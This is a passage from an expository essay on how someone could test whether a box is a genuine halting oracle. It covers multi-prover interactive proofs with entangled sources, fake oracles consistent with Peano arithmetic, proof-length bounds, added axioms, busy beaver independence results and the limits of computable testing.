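An owner with two isolated sources can check much longer proofs, as another example from Ji and colleagues shows. The example uses a large graph in which every vertex has the same number of edges. The sources claim that its vertices can be divided into two groups so that at least 90 per cent of the edges run between the groups. The owner knows that if this is false, no division achieves more than 60 per cent.

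In each round, the owner picks an edge at random and sends each source one of its two ends, chosen at random independently for each source. Each source replies with a group, 0 or 1. The two sources pass if they received the same vertex and gave the same answer, or received different vertices and gave different answers. Honest sources follow an agreed division and pass with probability at least 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.95. Ji and colleagues show that cheats pass with probability at most 0.9. Over 10,000 rounds, honest sources would pass about 9,500 times or more, and cheats would pass at most 9,000 times on average.

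A single source that saw both vertices could pass every time by answering 0 and 0 if they were the same, and 0 and 1 if they were different. An isolated source does not know which vertex the other one received, so it needs an answer for every vertex that will fit the other source's answers. These answers divide the graph's vertices into two groups. The owner looks at only one edge per round, so the graph can be exponentially larger than anything the owner could read, as long as a short program can produce its edges on request.

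NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of up to exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. Any claim a computer could settle within about 2^1,000 steps falls into this class, whether the answer is "yes" or "no". To check such a claim, the owner would need a second box, which the aliens in Dai's story are willing to sell.

This only partly helps with Friedman's question about whether a strong theory has a contradiction of at most 2^100 bits. If it has one, the sources could prove that it does. But nearly everyone expects that it has none, and nobody knows whether problems that require confirming the absence of such a contradiction are in NEXPTIME.

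### Finney's worry about P = NP

In a reply to Dai's story, the cryptographer Hal Finney (2005) suggested a less extravagant explanation for the box. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and nobody has proved that it differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The aliens might have discovered that P = NP and built a fast method for every NP problem into the box. Success on a problem that humans have already solved might then show only that the box has more computing power than humanity. An unsolved problem with a checkable answer is in NP, so the box could solve it without being a halting oracle. Finney found it much easier to imagine that P = NP than that a halting oracle could exist, and he asked whether any harder tests would tell the two apart.

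Interactive proofs let the box's owner check some answers that have no known quick check. Finney gave the example of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, where he knew of no efficient way to confirm that a proposed route is the shortest. That claim is in PSPACE, so the box could prove it to an owner who had secret coin tosses. An NP solver could probably do this too, because it could search for a shorter route and fail to find one. It would also pass the graph test. But as far as anyone knows, P = NP would not make the hardest problems in PSPACE easy. Mathematicians have proved that the hardest problems in NEXPTIME have no polynomial-time solution, whether or not P = NP.

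A box that passed tests at these levels would be hard to explain as an NP solver, though an ordinary computer with far more computing power could still pass any finite number of the tests.

### Can a longer computation always pass?

In 2011, a participant in an online discussion of halting oracles suggested that anyone who owned one should be able to prove it, just as aliens who had solved chess could prove that they had without revealing the solution. Another participant disagreed, arguing that any check people carry out is a finite computation, so a longer finite computation can work out which answers will pass. On this view, no such check could show that a source is a halting oracle.

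This is right about every test described so far, but the checker need not accept a false verdict. If two graphs are isomorphic, a cheat who claims they are not will fail half the rounds on average, even with unlimited computing power.

The argument also shows why the protocols above cannot cover every halting claim. When two isolated sources rely on a prearranged plan, a given list of questions and answers allows only finitely many plans, so a computer could try them all and calculate the best chance of passing. If every claim that a program halts had such a protocol, this calculation would solve the halting problem.

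The calculation no longer works if the sources share *entangled* particles. Measurements on these particles can agree in ways that no prearranged plan can match, although they cannot be used to send a message. In a simple game that Ji and colleagues describe, each source receives a random bit and replies with a bit. To win, the sources must give different replies if both received a 1 and the same reply otherwise. With a prearranged plan, they win at most 75 per cent of the time, but with entangled particles they can win about 85 per cent. In more complicated games, more entanglement can allow better strategies, and there is no limit on how much the sources might share. A computer can keep searching for better strategies, but in general it cannot tell whether any remain.

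### Proving that a program halts

Ji and colleagues show how to turn any program M into a one-round game that a polynomial-time checker can run with two isolated sources. If M halts, sources with suitable entangled particles can win every time. If M never halts, they win with probability at most 1/2, however much entanglement they share, so sources falsely claiming that M halts win N successive rounds with probability at most 2^(−N). This result is called MIP\* = RE. MIP\* is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a checker can confirm by questioning isolated, entangled sources, and RE is the class whose "yes" answers a computer can eventually confirm, as it can for "M halts".

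The construction uses an endless series of games. In game n, the checker does the following:

1. Run M for n steps. If M stops, the sources win, whatever they answer.
2. Otherwise, play a compressed version of game 2^n.

Compression transfers most of the checker's work to the sources. The sources generate the long questions themselves by measuring their entangled particles, and the checker runs further tests to catch them if they measure the wrong thing. Instead of reading the long answers, the checker samples parts of a specially encoded proof that those answers would have won. Finally, the checker plays many copies of the game at once to bring a cheat's chance of winning back down to 1/2. If the sources can always win the original game, they can always win the compressed one, and if they can win the original with probability at most 1/2, the same limit applies to the compressed game. Winning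 the compressed game with probability above 1/2 also takes at least as much entanglement as winning the original with probability above 1/2.

Suppose M stops after 1,000 steps. The sources then win game 1,000 and all later games automatically. Leaving aside some technical constants, they can also win game 10, which is a compressed version of game 1,024. They can therefore win game 4, which compresses game 16, then game 2, and finally game 1, the one they actually play.

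If M never stops, the sources never win automatically. Winning game 1 more than half the time takes at least as much entanglement as winning game 2 that often, which takes at least as much as game 4, then game 16, and so on. The amount grows without limit, so no finite amount is enough.

Honest sources don't need a halting oracle to prove that M halts, because running M until it stops tells them how to win the game. But the entanglement they need can grow with M's running time. Some six-state machines halt only after so many steps that the number has to be written as a tower of exponents, and no physical device could run such a machine or hold that much entanglement. A true oracle might know immediately that the machine halts but be unable to prove it.

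Two boxes that print only correct verdicts would not be enough either. Verdicts fixed in advance amount to a prearranged plan, and for some halting programs no prearranged plan wins reliably. The supplier would have to build shared entanglement into the boxes, but would not have to reveal any trade secrets. *Two prover perfect zero knowledge for MIP\** (2024) gives a version of the protocol in which the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true.

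In principle, this method covers the half of Friedman's question that NEXPTIME may not cover. A program can examine every string of up to 2^100 bits and halt only if none of them is a contradiction in the theory. If the program halts, there is no contradiction within that length. Honest sources would have to examine about 2^(2^100) strings, or find a shorter proof, before they could play.

The sources also need high-quality entanglement. *Nonlocal games with noisy maximally entangled states are decidable* (2021) shows that a computer can approximate the best winning probability if the sources share only copies of a certain kind of noisy entangled state. So for some halting programs, honest sources with only this noisy entanglement cannot win more than, say, three quarters of the time. If they could do so for every halting program, a computer could solve the halting problem by approximating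 their best winning probability.

The proof that MIP\* = RE is very long, so an owner who relied on it would have to consider whether it contains a mistake. In a revised version, Ji and colleagues report that they used large language models to formalise the main result in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and that the formalisation departs from the written argument in minor ways.

### Proving that a program never halts

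A different mathematical model of entanglement makes it possible to prove the opposite answer. In the *tensor-product model*, which Ji and colleagues use, each source measures its own separate physical system. In the *commuting-operator model*, both sources may measure a single shared system, as long as the order of their measurements makes no difference. The two models allow the same results when the quantum state space has finitely many dimensions, but when it has infinitely many, the commuting-operator model allows some results that the tensor-product model doesn't.

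Lin (2025), in *MIPco=coRE*, turns any program M into a game that commuting-operator sources can always win if M never halts. If M halts, they win with probability less than 1/2, so cheats again survive N rounds with probability below 2^(−N). (coRE is the class of problems whose "no" answers a computer can eventually confirm.)

Lin shows that the compression method of Ji and colleagues also works in this model. The proof needs a known procedure that calculates lower and lower upper bounds on how often commuting-operator sources can win a game. If they cannot always win, it eventually proves this. In a simplified version of Lin's argument, the checker does the following in game n:

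1. Run M for n steps. If M stops, the sources lose, whatever they answer.
2. Otherwise, spend n steps looking for a proof that the sources cannot always win game 1. If there is one, the sources win game n automatically.
3. Otherwise, play a compressed version of game n + 1.

The checker can never find the proof in step 2. If it did, the sources could always win game n, and compression would let them always win game 1, which contradicts the proof. So if M stops after T steps, the sources lose game T, and compression keeps their chance of winning game 1 below 1/2. If M never stops, the search in step 2 goes on forever without finding a proof. It would eventually find one if the sources could not always win game 1, so they can always win it.

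This argument shows that a winning strategy exists, but not how to build sources that could carry it out. Running M does not help, because M never halts. For some programs that never halt, sources that obey the tensor-product model win Lin's game at most half the time. If they could win more than half the time for every such program, a computer could confirm that a program never halts by searching for a tensor-product strategy that does so, and this would solve the halting problem. The reply to the 2011 argument is therefore stronger here than for "M halts", because for these programs no finite computation would let isolated sources pass reliably, even with unlimited ordinary entanglement.

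Nature may not allow the necessary correlations. In that case, a true oracle could correctly answer that M never halts and still lose the game, so losing would not show that M halts. Winning repeatedly would be convincing in either model, because commuting-operator sources can do everything that tensor-product sources can.

The same is not true of the game for proving that M halts. Ji and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that commuting-operator sources cannot always win the program's own halting game, and stops if it finds one. If it stopped, tensor-product sources could always win the game, and so could commuting-operator sources, which would contradict the proof. The program therefore never stops and no such proof exists, so commuting-operator sources can always win. If nature allowed commuting-operator correlations, cheating sources could convince the owner that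 this program halts when it does not.

An experiment could in principle show that nature allows more than the tensor-product model. Ji and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that their game would need no more than about 10^20 questions and answers. Lin (2026), in the thesis *MIPco = coRE*, considers a game of that size impractical to test. Lin also proves that no program can determine, for every game, whether the best chances of winning in the two models are equal or differ by more than a fixed amount. Infinitely many games would distinguish the models, Lin points out, but a brute-force computer search is not a way to find them.

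### Keeping the sources apart

Any test that uses two sources must limit their communication during the test, but it need not prevent it entirely. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall, 2026) proves that for any polynomial limit on the number of bits the sources exchange, there are protocols that still work for all of NEXPTIME and, if the sources share entanglement, for all of RE. The protocols ask the sources to win many copies of a game at once, and a few leaked bits cannot help them do this.

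A simple calculation shows why. Suppose cheats can pass with probability q if they exchange k bits. Without communicating, they could agree beforehand on a random guess at those k bits and act as if they had exchanged them. The guess is right with probability 2^(−k), so they would pass with probability at least q · 2^(−k). If isolated cheats can pass N rounds with probability at most 2^(−N), then q is at most 2^(k − N). With 100 rounds and 20 leaked bits, cheats pass with probability at most 2^(−80).

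The owner still has to justify some limit on k because, as Asadi and colleagues note, sources that can send each other their whole questions are no better for the checker than a single source. The owner could put the boxes so far apart that light could not travel between them before they had to answer. Boxes that take an hour per question, like those in Dai's story, would have to be more than a billion kilometres apart, farther than Jupiter is from the Sun. The owner would also have to trust that no signal can travel faster than light, even though the boxes seem to do something that known physics gives no reason to expect.

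In a later online discussion, Kosoy accepted that a person could verify claims in NEXPTIME by using two sources that cannot communicate. A single source would also let the person verify claims beyond PSPACE if the person could reliably erase its memory. But Kosoy doubted that anyone could justify being highly certain of such assumptions.

The doubt matters because more rounds do not remove it. Suppose the owner has a credence of 0.01 that the sources are in contact and would pass even if their claim were false. If the owner's initial credence in the claim was 0.5, no number of successful rounds can raise it above about 0.99. If the initial credence was 0.01, the limit is about 0.5.

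## Consistency with arithmetic and the use of stronger axioms

The owner can also check whether the box's answers agree with a formal theory such as PA. In a 2012 online discussion of halting oracles, one participant described a fake that would pass this check. It searches every possible PA proof of up to N symbols and answers "halts" by default.

The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with N, so the fake needs exponentially more computing power than the owner. Suppose it has that much, and that N exceeds the length of any proof the owner could write out. If the owner can run a program until it stops, the record of the run amounts to a PA proof that the program halts, and the fake will find that proof too. The fake will also find any PA proof the owner can produce that a program never halts. It is wrong only about programs that run forever when the owner cannot prove this in PA.

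### Questions that catch the fake

Another participant suggested asking about the program that searches for a contradiction in PA. If PA is consistent, the fake finds no proof either way and answers "halts". Nobody can refute that answer within PA, but an owner who believes PA is consistent will conclude the box is a fake.

The fake's inventor then proposed changing its default answer to "does not halt". With that change, the fake could be wrong only about a program that halts but whose shortest proof of halting is longer than N symbols. The other participant offered two such programs.

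One of these programs checks all PA proofs of up to N^c symbols, for a suitably large c. If it finds a contradiction, it loops forever; otherwise it halts. If PA is consistent, the program halts, and PA can prove that it does, but only with a proof longer than N symbols.

The other program, r, refers to its own text. It searches all PA proofs of up to M symbols, where M is at least N, for a proof that r halts. If it finds one, it loops forever. Otherwise it halts.

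1. Suppose that PA has a proof of at most M symbols that r halts.
2. Then r finds such a proof and loops. PA can verify this, so PA also proves that r never halts.
3. PA is then inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, there is no such proof, and r halts when it reaches the end of its list.

The fake finds no proof that r halts, so it wrongly answers "does not halt". The owner does not need to know N to write r, because any M that is too large works, and a number such as 2^1,000 takes only a few symbols to write.

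The same trick works against a fake that answers "halts" by default. Let s be a program that halts if it finds a PA proof of up to M symbols that s never halts, and otherwise loops forever. If PA is consistent, s never halts, and PA has no proof of this with M symbols or fewer. The fake finds nothing about either r or s, so it gives its default answer for both and is wrong about exactly one.

The questioner wins each time by trusting an axiom that the fake does not use, that PA is consistent. But the fake's designer can adopt this axiom too. With it, the three steps above become a short formal proof that r halts, and a fake that searches for proofs in the stronger theory will find it. The questioner must then ask about contradictions in the stronger theory and believe that this theory is also consistent.

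### How long the proofs have to be

Con(n) is the claim that no PA proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Any proof that the N^c program halts gives a proof of Con(N^c) with little extra work, so the question is how long a proof of Con(N^c) must be. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews what is known. Friedman showed that a proof of Con(n) must have at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0.

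The argument is a finite version of Gödel's. Let δ(n) be a sentence stating that δ(n) has no PA proof of n symbols or fewer. If PA is consistent, δ(n) is true, and every PA proof of it is longer than n symbols. PA also has a short proof that Con(m) implies δ(n), where m is some polynomial in n, because a proof of δ(n) in n symbols or fewer would lead to a proof of a contradiction in at most m symbols. So a short enough proof of Con(m) would give a proof of δ(n) in n symbols or fewer, which cannot exist. If m is about n², for example, a proof of Con(m) needs about √m symbols, and ε is 1/2.

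Suppose ε is 1/2 and the fake searches all proofs of up to 10^12 symbols. The owner can ask about a program that checks all PA proofs of up to 10^30 symbols for a contradiction. Any proof that this program halts has at least roughly 10^15 symbols, so the fake won't find one.

The fake's designer can respond by increasing N, and a moderate increase is enough. Pudlák proved in 1986 that PA has proofs of Con(n) whose length is at most polynomial in n. A proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity. PA can define truth for such formulas and prove that every line is true, so the last line is not 0 = 1. Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom makes the proof of Con(n) far shorter. Con(n) then follows by substituting n into the general statement, and the length of the proof grows only with the number of digits in n.

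The owner would do better to ask questions whose PA-proofs are too long for a PA-based fake to produce. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory T proves that S is consistent, then no polynomial in n bounds the length of the shortest S-proofs that T has no contradiction of up to n symbols. If he is right, PA has no polynomial-length proofs that PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" has no contradiction of up to n symbols. A proof of the conjecture would show that P ≠ NP, so nobody expects one soon.

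Not every new axiom would be enough. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) considers PA plus a "slow" consistency statement, which is weaker than full consistency but still unprovable in PA. PA has polynomial-length proofs that no proof of up to n symbols in this theory derives a contradiction.

None of these tests helps an owner who doubts that PA is consistent. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a hypothetical doubter, Ulphia, who finds meaning only in claims that PA has no contradiction up to some feasible length. She might accept a proof of such a claim in a weaker system that she trusts. But if conjectures like Pudlák's are right, any proof that someone could show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so it might not convince her that looking for a contradiction is pointless.

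### Proofs that depend on trusting the source

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use a similar argument about AI systems that may answer a question or abstain. They call a system *accurate* if it never gives a false answer, and *trusted* by a group of people if the group assumes it is accurate. A *human-level* system can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be all three.

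The proof uses the system's code to write a program G, which takes as input a program P and a record of the system's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P halts on every input, G runs P on the same input, the pair of P and the record, and outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise G stops at once. If the system is accurate, G halts on every input, but the system can never give that verdict about G, because G, given the record of that verdict, would have to output something different from its own output. People who trust the system can therefore prove a fact about G that the system can never output.

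These people have the same advantage as the questioner in the 2012 discussion, because their proof assumes that the system is accurate. The proof is only as good as their reasons for trusting the system, and the definition of trust does not require them to have any. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that extending the system to handle G does not help for long, because the extended system has a new G of its own.

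They also prove a version for probabilities. Suppose a system always finishes and any probability it gives for halting or not halting is within 0.25 of the true one. Then there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains.

Both results apply to a proof-searching source that outputs "don't know" instead of a default answer, but not to a true halting oracle, because they require the system to be a program.

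### What agreement with PA guarantees

If the box is a theory-consistent source for PA, its answers must be consistent with PA when taken together, not just one at a time. Suppose it answers "halts" for a program that searches for a contradiction in PA. The owner could then ask about two variants of this program, one that halts exactly when the search ends after an even number of steps and one that halts exactly when it ends after an odd number. PA alone cannot refute "does not halt" for either variant, but if the box gives that answer for both, it contradicts its answer about the original search.

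Since PA proves every true claim that a program halts, every "does not halt" from a theory-consistent source is true. The source can err only by answering "halts" for a program that never halts but that PA cannot prove never halts. If the owner knew that the box was theory-consistent, a single "does not halt" for a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would establish the conjecture.

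No ordinary program can be a theory-consistent source for every halting claim.

1. For any program p, let p′ be a program that runs p, halts if p outputs 0, and loops forever if p outputs anything else.
2. If p outputs 0, PA proves that p′ halts. If p outputs 1, PA proves that p′ never halts. A theory-consistent source has to agree in both cases, but if p never stops it may be free to give either answer about p′.
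3. Suppose that a program D is a theory-consistent source. Write a program q that runs D on q′, then outputs 1 if D's answer is "halts" and 0 if it is "does not halt".
4. If q outputs 1, PA proves that q′ never halts, although D answered "halts". If q outputs 0, PA proves that q′ halts, although D answered "does not halt". Either way, D contradicts PA.

The programs that output 0 and the programs that output 1 are *computably inseparable*. This means that no program can sort all programs into two groups so that every program that outputs 0 is in one group and every program that outputs 1 is in the other.

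A theory-consistent source can do something no computer can do, but it may still be much weaker than a halting oracle. This follows from the *low basis theorem*, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare published in 1972. The theorem applies to a tree in which each path is a list of answers, one for each program in some fixed order. A path ends when a computer finds a contradiction between PA and the answers on it. The infinite paths are exactly the theory-consistent sources. The theorem implies that at least one of them is *low*, meaning that a true halting oracle could determine whether any program that consults this source will halt.

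A low source cannot give the owner the true halting answers, even indirectly. If a program could compute them by consulting the source, then programs with access to the source could do anything that programs with a true oracle can do. Because the source is low, the oracle could then solve the halting problem for programs that consult the oracle itself, which the diagonal proof rules out.

We can find a low source by going through the programs that can consult a source, one at a time. For each program, we ask whether any remaining infinite path would keep it running forever. If so, we keep only the paths that do. If not, the program halts whichever remaining path it consults. A true halting oracle can answer each of these questions, because a computer can eventually recognise that a part of the tree has no infinite path.

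No program could correct all of a low source's mistakes, however many follow-up questions it asked the source. The source must be wrong about infinitely many programs, since a finite table could correct any finite number of errors.

### Halting after a non-standard number of steps

The wrong answers of a theory-consistent source are true in some non-standard model of PA. We can show that such models exist by adding a new symbol c to PA, along with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough ordinary number satisfies those, so the enlarged theory is consistent if PA is. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory has a model. In a model of the enlarged theory, c is non-standard, meaning that it is larger than every ordinary number. The model also contains c + 1, 2c and c − 1, and it has no smallest non-standard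 number, because subtracting 1 from a non-standard number gives another one.

By the same theorem, if the box's answers are consistent with PA, then they are all true in some model of PA. If the box's answer is "halts" for a program that never halts, the program does halt in that model, after a non-standard number of steps.

Suppose the box says the search for a contradiction in PA will halt, and the owner wants to know after how many steps. The owner can enter programs that run the search, count its steps, and halt only if the final count has a particular property. The box might answer that the count is even and that its last digit is 4. The owner could get the last 100 digits this way without finding any inconsistency in the answers. But if the owner asks whether the count has more than a million digits, the box will say yes, as it will for 2^1,000 digits or any other ordinary number of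 digits.

If the search did halt, the answer would eventually change to "no". But some programs that halt run for so long that the owner would never reach that point, so a long series of "yes" answers is not enough to show that the box is wrong.

### Adding axioms to rule out more fakes

Each true axiom the owner adds to PA can rule out more false sources, as the consistency of PA did above. But no true theory whose axioms a program can list will rule out every false source.

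Suppose that T is such a theory and that the true oracle is the only source consistent with it. Let p be any program that never halts. If T could not prove this, T plus "p halts" would be consistent and so have a model. The halting claims true in this model would give another source consistent with T, which contradicts the assumption. So T would have to prove every true claim that a program never halts. As with PA, that would let a computer solve the halting problem. The low basis theorem again shows that, however many true axioms a program lists, some source consistent with all of them is low, so no program can recover the true halting answers from it.

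#### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

In 1939 Turing studied what happens if one keeps adding axioms without end. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) describes his method in modern terms. The method starts with PA and, at each stage, adds the axiom "if the theory so far proves φ, then φ is true" for every sentence φ of arithmetic. When φ is 0 = 1, this axiom means that the theory so far is consistent. Stage ω combines the axioms of all the finite stages, and is followed by stage ω + 1, and so on. Turing proved that for any program that never halts, some way of describing the stages up to ω + 1 leads to a proof that the program never halts.

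This doesn't contradict the result above, because no single description works for every program. The descriptions also have the answer built into them, as a simpler example shows. Let p be a program that never halts, and let U be the theory whose axioms are those of PA, plus 0 = 1 if p ever halts. Since p never halts, U has the same axioms as PA. But if we state the consistency of U in terms of this definition, it immediately implies that p never halts. PA plus "U is consistent" can therefore prove that p never halts, even if PA alone cannot. The owner has no reason to accept this axiom without already knowing that p never halts. Turing's proof uses a similar trick in its description of the stages.

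In 1962, Solomon Feferman extended this result with stronger axioms, which state that for every number x, if the theory so far proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true. With these axioms, every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof at some stage, if the stages are suitably described. Pakhomov and colleagues calculate how many stages are needed. If a true sentence begins with "for every" and has 2n + 1 alternating quantifiers ("for every", "there is", "for every" and so on), ω^n + 1 stages are enough.

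Feferman also found infinite sequences of descriptions whose theories together prove every truth of arithmetic. But as *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) explains, identifying such a sequence is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic. An owner who could identify one could therefore answer halting questions without the box.

Adding stages makes a theory meaningfully stronger if the descriptions are natural, with no answers hidden in them. The owner can add a few such stages to PA and use each one to test the box on new programs.

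#### Large cardinals and busy beaver numbers

Axioms about very large infinite sets, called large cardinal axioms, make it possible to prove much more. Just as ZFC proves that PA is consistent, ZFC plus the axiom that a measurable cardinal exists proves that ZFC is consistent. An owner who accepts a large cardinal axiom can write versions of r and s that search for proofs in ZFC, and use them to catch a fake that relies on ZFC. But the stronger the axiom, the less certain most people are that it is true, or even consistent.

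*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) also describes using the exact value of a busy beaver number as an axiom. Suppose an n-state machine searches for a contradiction in a theory T, and b is the true value of BB(n). If the machine has not stopped after b steps, it never will. So if T is consistent, PA plus the axiom BB(n) = b proves that it is. Adding the true value of BB(n) for every n would settle every halting claim. But no program can list all these values, and for large n the owner would have to learn b from the box or something like it.

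### Machines that ZFC cannot settle

In 2016 Yedidia and Aaronson, in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, described an explicit machine with 7,910 states whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, assuming that certain large cardinal axioms are consistent. Others have since found much smaller ones. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records, including these:

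| Date | States | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The 7,910-state machine relies on a result by Friedman that has no published proof. The record 215-state machine searches directly for a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. ZF and ZFC prove that exactly the same machines never halt.

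Since the value of BB(5) has been proved, the smallest n for which ZFC cannot settle BB(n) is between 6 and 215, if ZFC is sound. Aaronson has conjectured that this n is at most 20 for ZFC and at most 10 for PA. The smallest machine designed specifically for PA has 372 states, but the 215-state machine gives a tighter upper bound for PA because PA is weaker than ZF. For ZFC plus the axiom that there are arbitrarily large "subtle" cardinals, another kind of large cardinal, the smallest known machine has 493 states.

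The 215-state machine is still too big for Friedman's crystal ball, which is limited to machines with 100 quadruples. It would need up to 858 quadruples if converted in the same way as the 25-state machine for Goldbach's conjecture.

This machine is only a limited test of a box that accepts longer programs. If ZF is consistent, the correct answer is "does not halt", and a time-limited source will give that answer too. The owner also needs questions like r, for which the correct answer is "halts".

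### When the box contradicts an axiom

If the box answers "halts" for the 215-state machine, then either ZF is inconsistent or the box is wrong. The owner can ask further questions to extract the supposed proof of a contradiction one symbol at a time. Anyone can check the proof if it is short enough to write down. Otherwise, the owner has to weigh confidence in the box against confidence in ZF.

Suppose that, before asking, the owner gives a credence of 0.01 to ZF being inconsistent and treats this as independent of whether the box is an oracle. Suppose also that a box that is not an oracle is certain to answer "halts". Bayes's rule then gives these results:

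| Credence in an oracle before the answer | Credence in an oracle after "halts" | Credence that ZF is inconsistent after "halts" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

An owner who was undecided about the box should mostly conclude that it is a fake, but one who was almost certain it was genuine should come to doubt ZF instead.

Taranovsky describes a case in which the owner might do neither. Suppose a device claims to decide every statement of *second-order arithmetic*, which deals with real numbers as well as natural numbers. All its answers seem right, except its answer that every real number is *constructible*. Gödel built the constructible sets in stages, adding at each stage only the sets definable from those already built. ZFC does not settle whether every real number is constructible, but if a measurable cardinal exists, some are not.

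The owner can either believe the device or conclude that "all real numbers" in its answers means only the constructible ones, and that the answers are correct for those. Taranovsky prefers the second interpretation but accepts that others may prefer the first. The choice depends on how strong the owner's reasons are for believing that non-constructible real numbers exist. Someone with no view on large cardinals has less reason to reinterpret the device's answers.

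Halting claims don't depend on which interpretation is right. The natural numbers are the same whether or not one restricts attention to constructible sets, so the same programs halt in both settings. The owner could disagree with the device about real numbers and still accept all its answers about halting.

An owner whose box answers "halts" for the search for a contradiction in PA could similarly reinterpret "halts" as "halts after a standard or non-standard number of steps". If the box is theory-consistent, there is a model of PA in which all its answers are correct in this sense, and its "does not halt" answers are also true in the ordinary sense. But this reinterpretation gives up more than Taranovsky's, because a "halts" answer no longer settles whether a program stops after an ordinary number of steps, which is what the owner wanted to know.

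## Whether tests can ever settle the matter

No finite series of tests can prove that the box is a halting oracle, or that an adding machine always adds correctly. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, credit the general argument to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who pointed out that nobody can review every case and that any case left out may be the exception. But the owner could settle for a credence that gets closer and closer to the truth as the tests go on forever, without ever reaching certainty.

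Computable tests can settle, in the limit, whether a source is a correct adding machine, but not whether a source that only answers "halts" or "does not halt" is always right. Kosoy made the general claim in an online debate with ricraz about how far mathematics can describe rational thought. It concerns the hypothesis that a source always gives the answers of some function h. If h is computable, some computable series of tests yields a credence that tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. No computable series of tests does this if h is uncomputable. Kosoy gave no proof in the debate, but for yes/no answers the claim follows from a theorem that Kelly and Schulte had already published.

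### Why no series of tests converges

In the computable case, the owner goes through the questions in order, calculates h's answer to each and compares it with the source's. After n matches the credence is n/(n + 1), and after any mismatch it drops to 0 and stays there.

For the uncomputable case, we can number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write the source's answers as an endless sequence of 1s and 0s, where 1 means "halts". A computable series of tests is a program C that, for each n in turn, reads the first n answers and calculates a credence. C may run other programs, search for proofs or do any other finite calculation before giving each credence. Suppose C's credence tends to 1 when the source's answers are the correct sequence, h, and to 0 when they are any other sequence.

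1. When the answers are h, the credence tends to 1, so there is a stage N from which it always stays above 1/2.
2. Call a finite list of answers *live* if C's credence is above 1/2 at every stage from N to the end of the list. Lists shorter than N all count as live. A computer can check whether a list is live, and cutting a live list short leaves a live list. The live lists therefore form a computable binary tree, in which each list has at most two continuations that are one answer longer.
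3. An endless path through this tree is a source whose credence stays above 1/2 forever. Its credence does not tend to 0, so it must be h. The tree therefore has only one endless path.
4. To calculate h's answer about program k, examine all the live lists of length k, then k + 1, and so on, until all those of some length agree about program k. The first answers of h are always among the live lists, so the answer they agree on is h's.
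5. This search must end. If it did not, there would be live lists of every length with the wrong answer about program k. *Kőnig's lemma* states that an infinite tree has an endless path if each point has only finitely many branches. There would then be an endless path with the wrong answer about program k, which contradicts step 3.

So h is computable after all. Logicians call the set of infinite paths through a computable tree *effectively closed*. The tests would make h the only member of an effectively closed set of binary sequences, and any sequence that is the only member of such a set is computable.

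The argument places no limit on the owner's time or memory, so a faster computer would not help. Choosing the tests by coin toss would not help either. If a randomised series of tests made the owner's credence converge to the truth with probability 1 for every source, the average credence over all possible tosses would converge too, and a computer can calculate that average at each stage without tossing coins.

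Suppose that C would come to believe a true halting oracle. A small change to the proof then shows that, for every k, there is a false source that agrees with the oracle about the first k programs and whose credence stays above 1/2 forever from stage N. If there were no such source for some k, the owner could start the search in step 4 from the oracle's first k answers and calculate all the others. By the low basis theorem, at least one such source is low, so no program could recover the true halting answers from it.

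### A signal that keeps coming back

Kelly and Schulte show that a computable method can meet a weaker standard for the halting function. It can settle permanently on rejection if the source is false and keep returning to acceptance if the source is true. In terms of credences, the credence rises above 1/2 infinitely often if and only if the source is a true oracle.

The owner can test the source in stages. At stage n, the owner reads the first n answers and runs the first n programs for n steps each.

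- If a program has stopped although the source answered "does not halt", the credence is 0 from then on.
- Otherwise, let k be the largest number, up to n, such that every program among the first k with the answer "halts" has in fact stopped. If k is higher than at any earlier stage, the credence is 3/4. If not, it is 1/4.

With a true oracle, every "halts" answer is eventually confirmed, so k keeps reaching new records and the credence keeps returning to 3/4. But if the source wrongly answers "halts" for program 1,000, k never gets past 999. There are then at most 999 records, and after the last one the credence stays at or below 1/4.

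No computable function of k bounds how long a record will take, because k can reach 1,000 only after every halting program among the first 1,000 has stopped. An owner who has waited a century for the next record therefore cannot tell whether the source is wrong or one of the programs is slow.

The owner could instead follow the rule "believe until refuted", raising the credence after each stage until a program halts that the source said would run forever. The owner will then always come to believe a true oracle, but will also come to believe any source whose only mistakes are answering "halts" for programs that run forever. If the source gives only yes/no answers, the owner must either doubt a true oracle again and again or believe some fakes forever.

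### Sources that state the halting time

The choice disappears if the source must also say when a program halts, so that its answer is either "never halts" or "halts at step t" for a specific number t. The owner can catch a false "halts at step t" by running the program for t steps, and a false "never halts" by running the program until it stops. Every mistake can then be detected in finite time, so "believe until refuted" converges to the truth.

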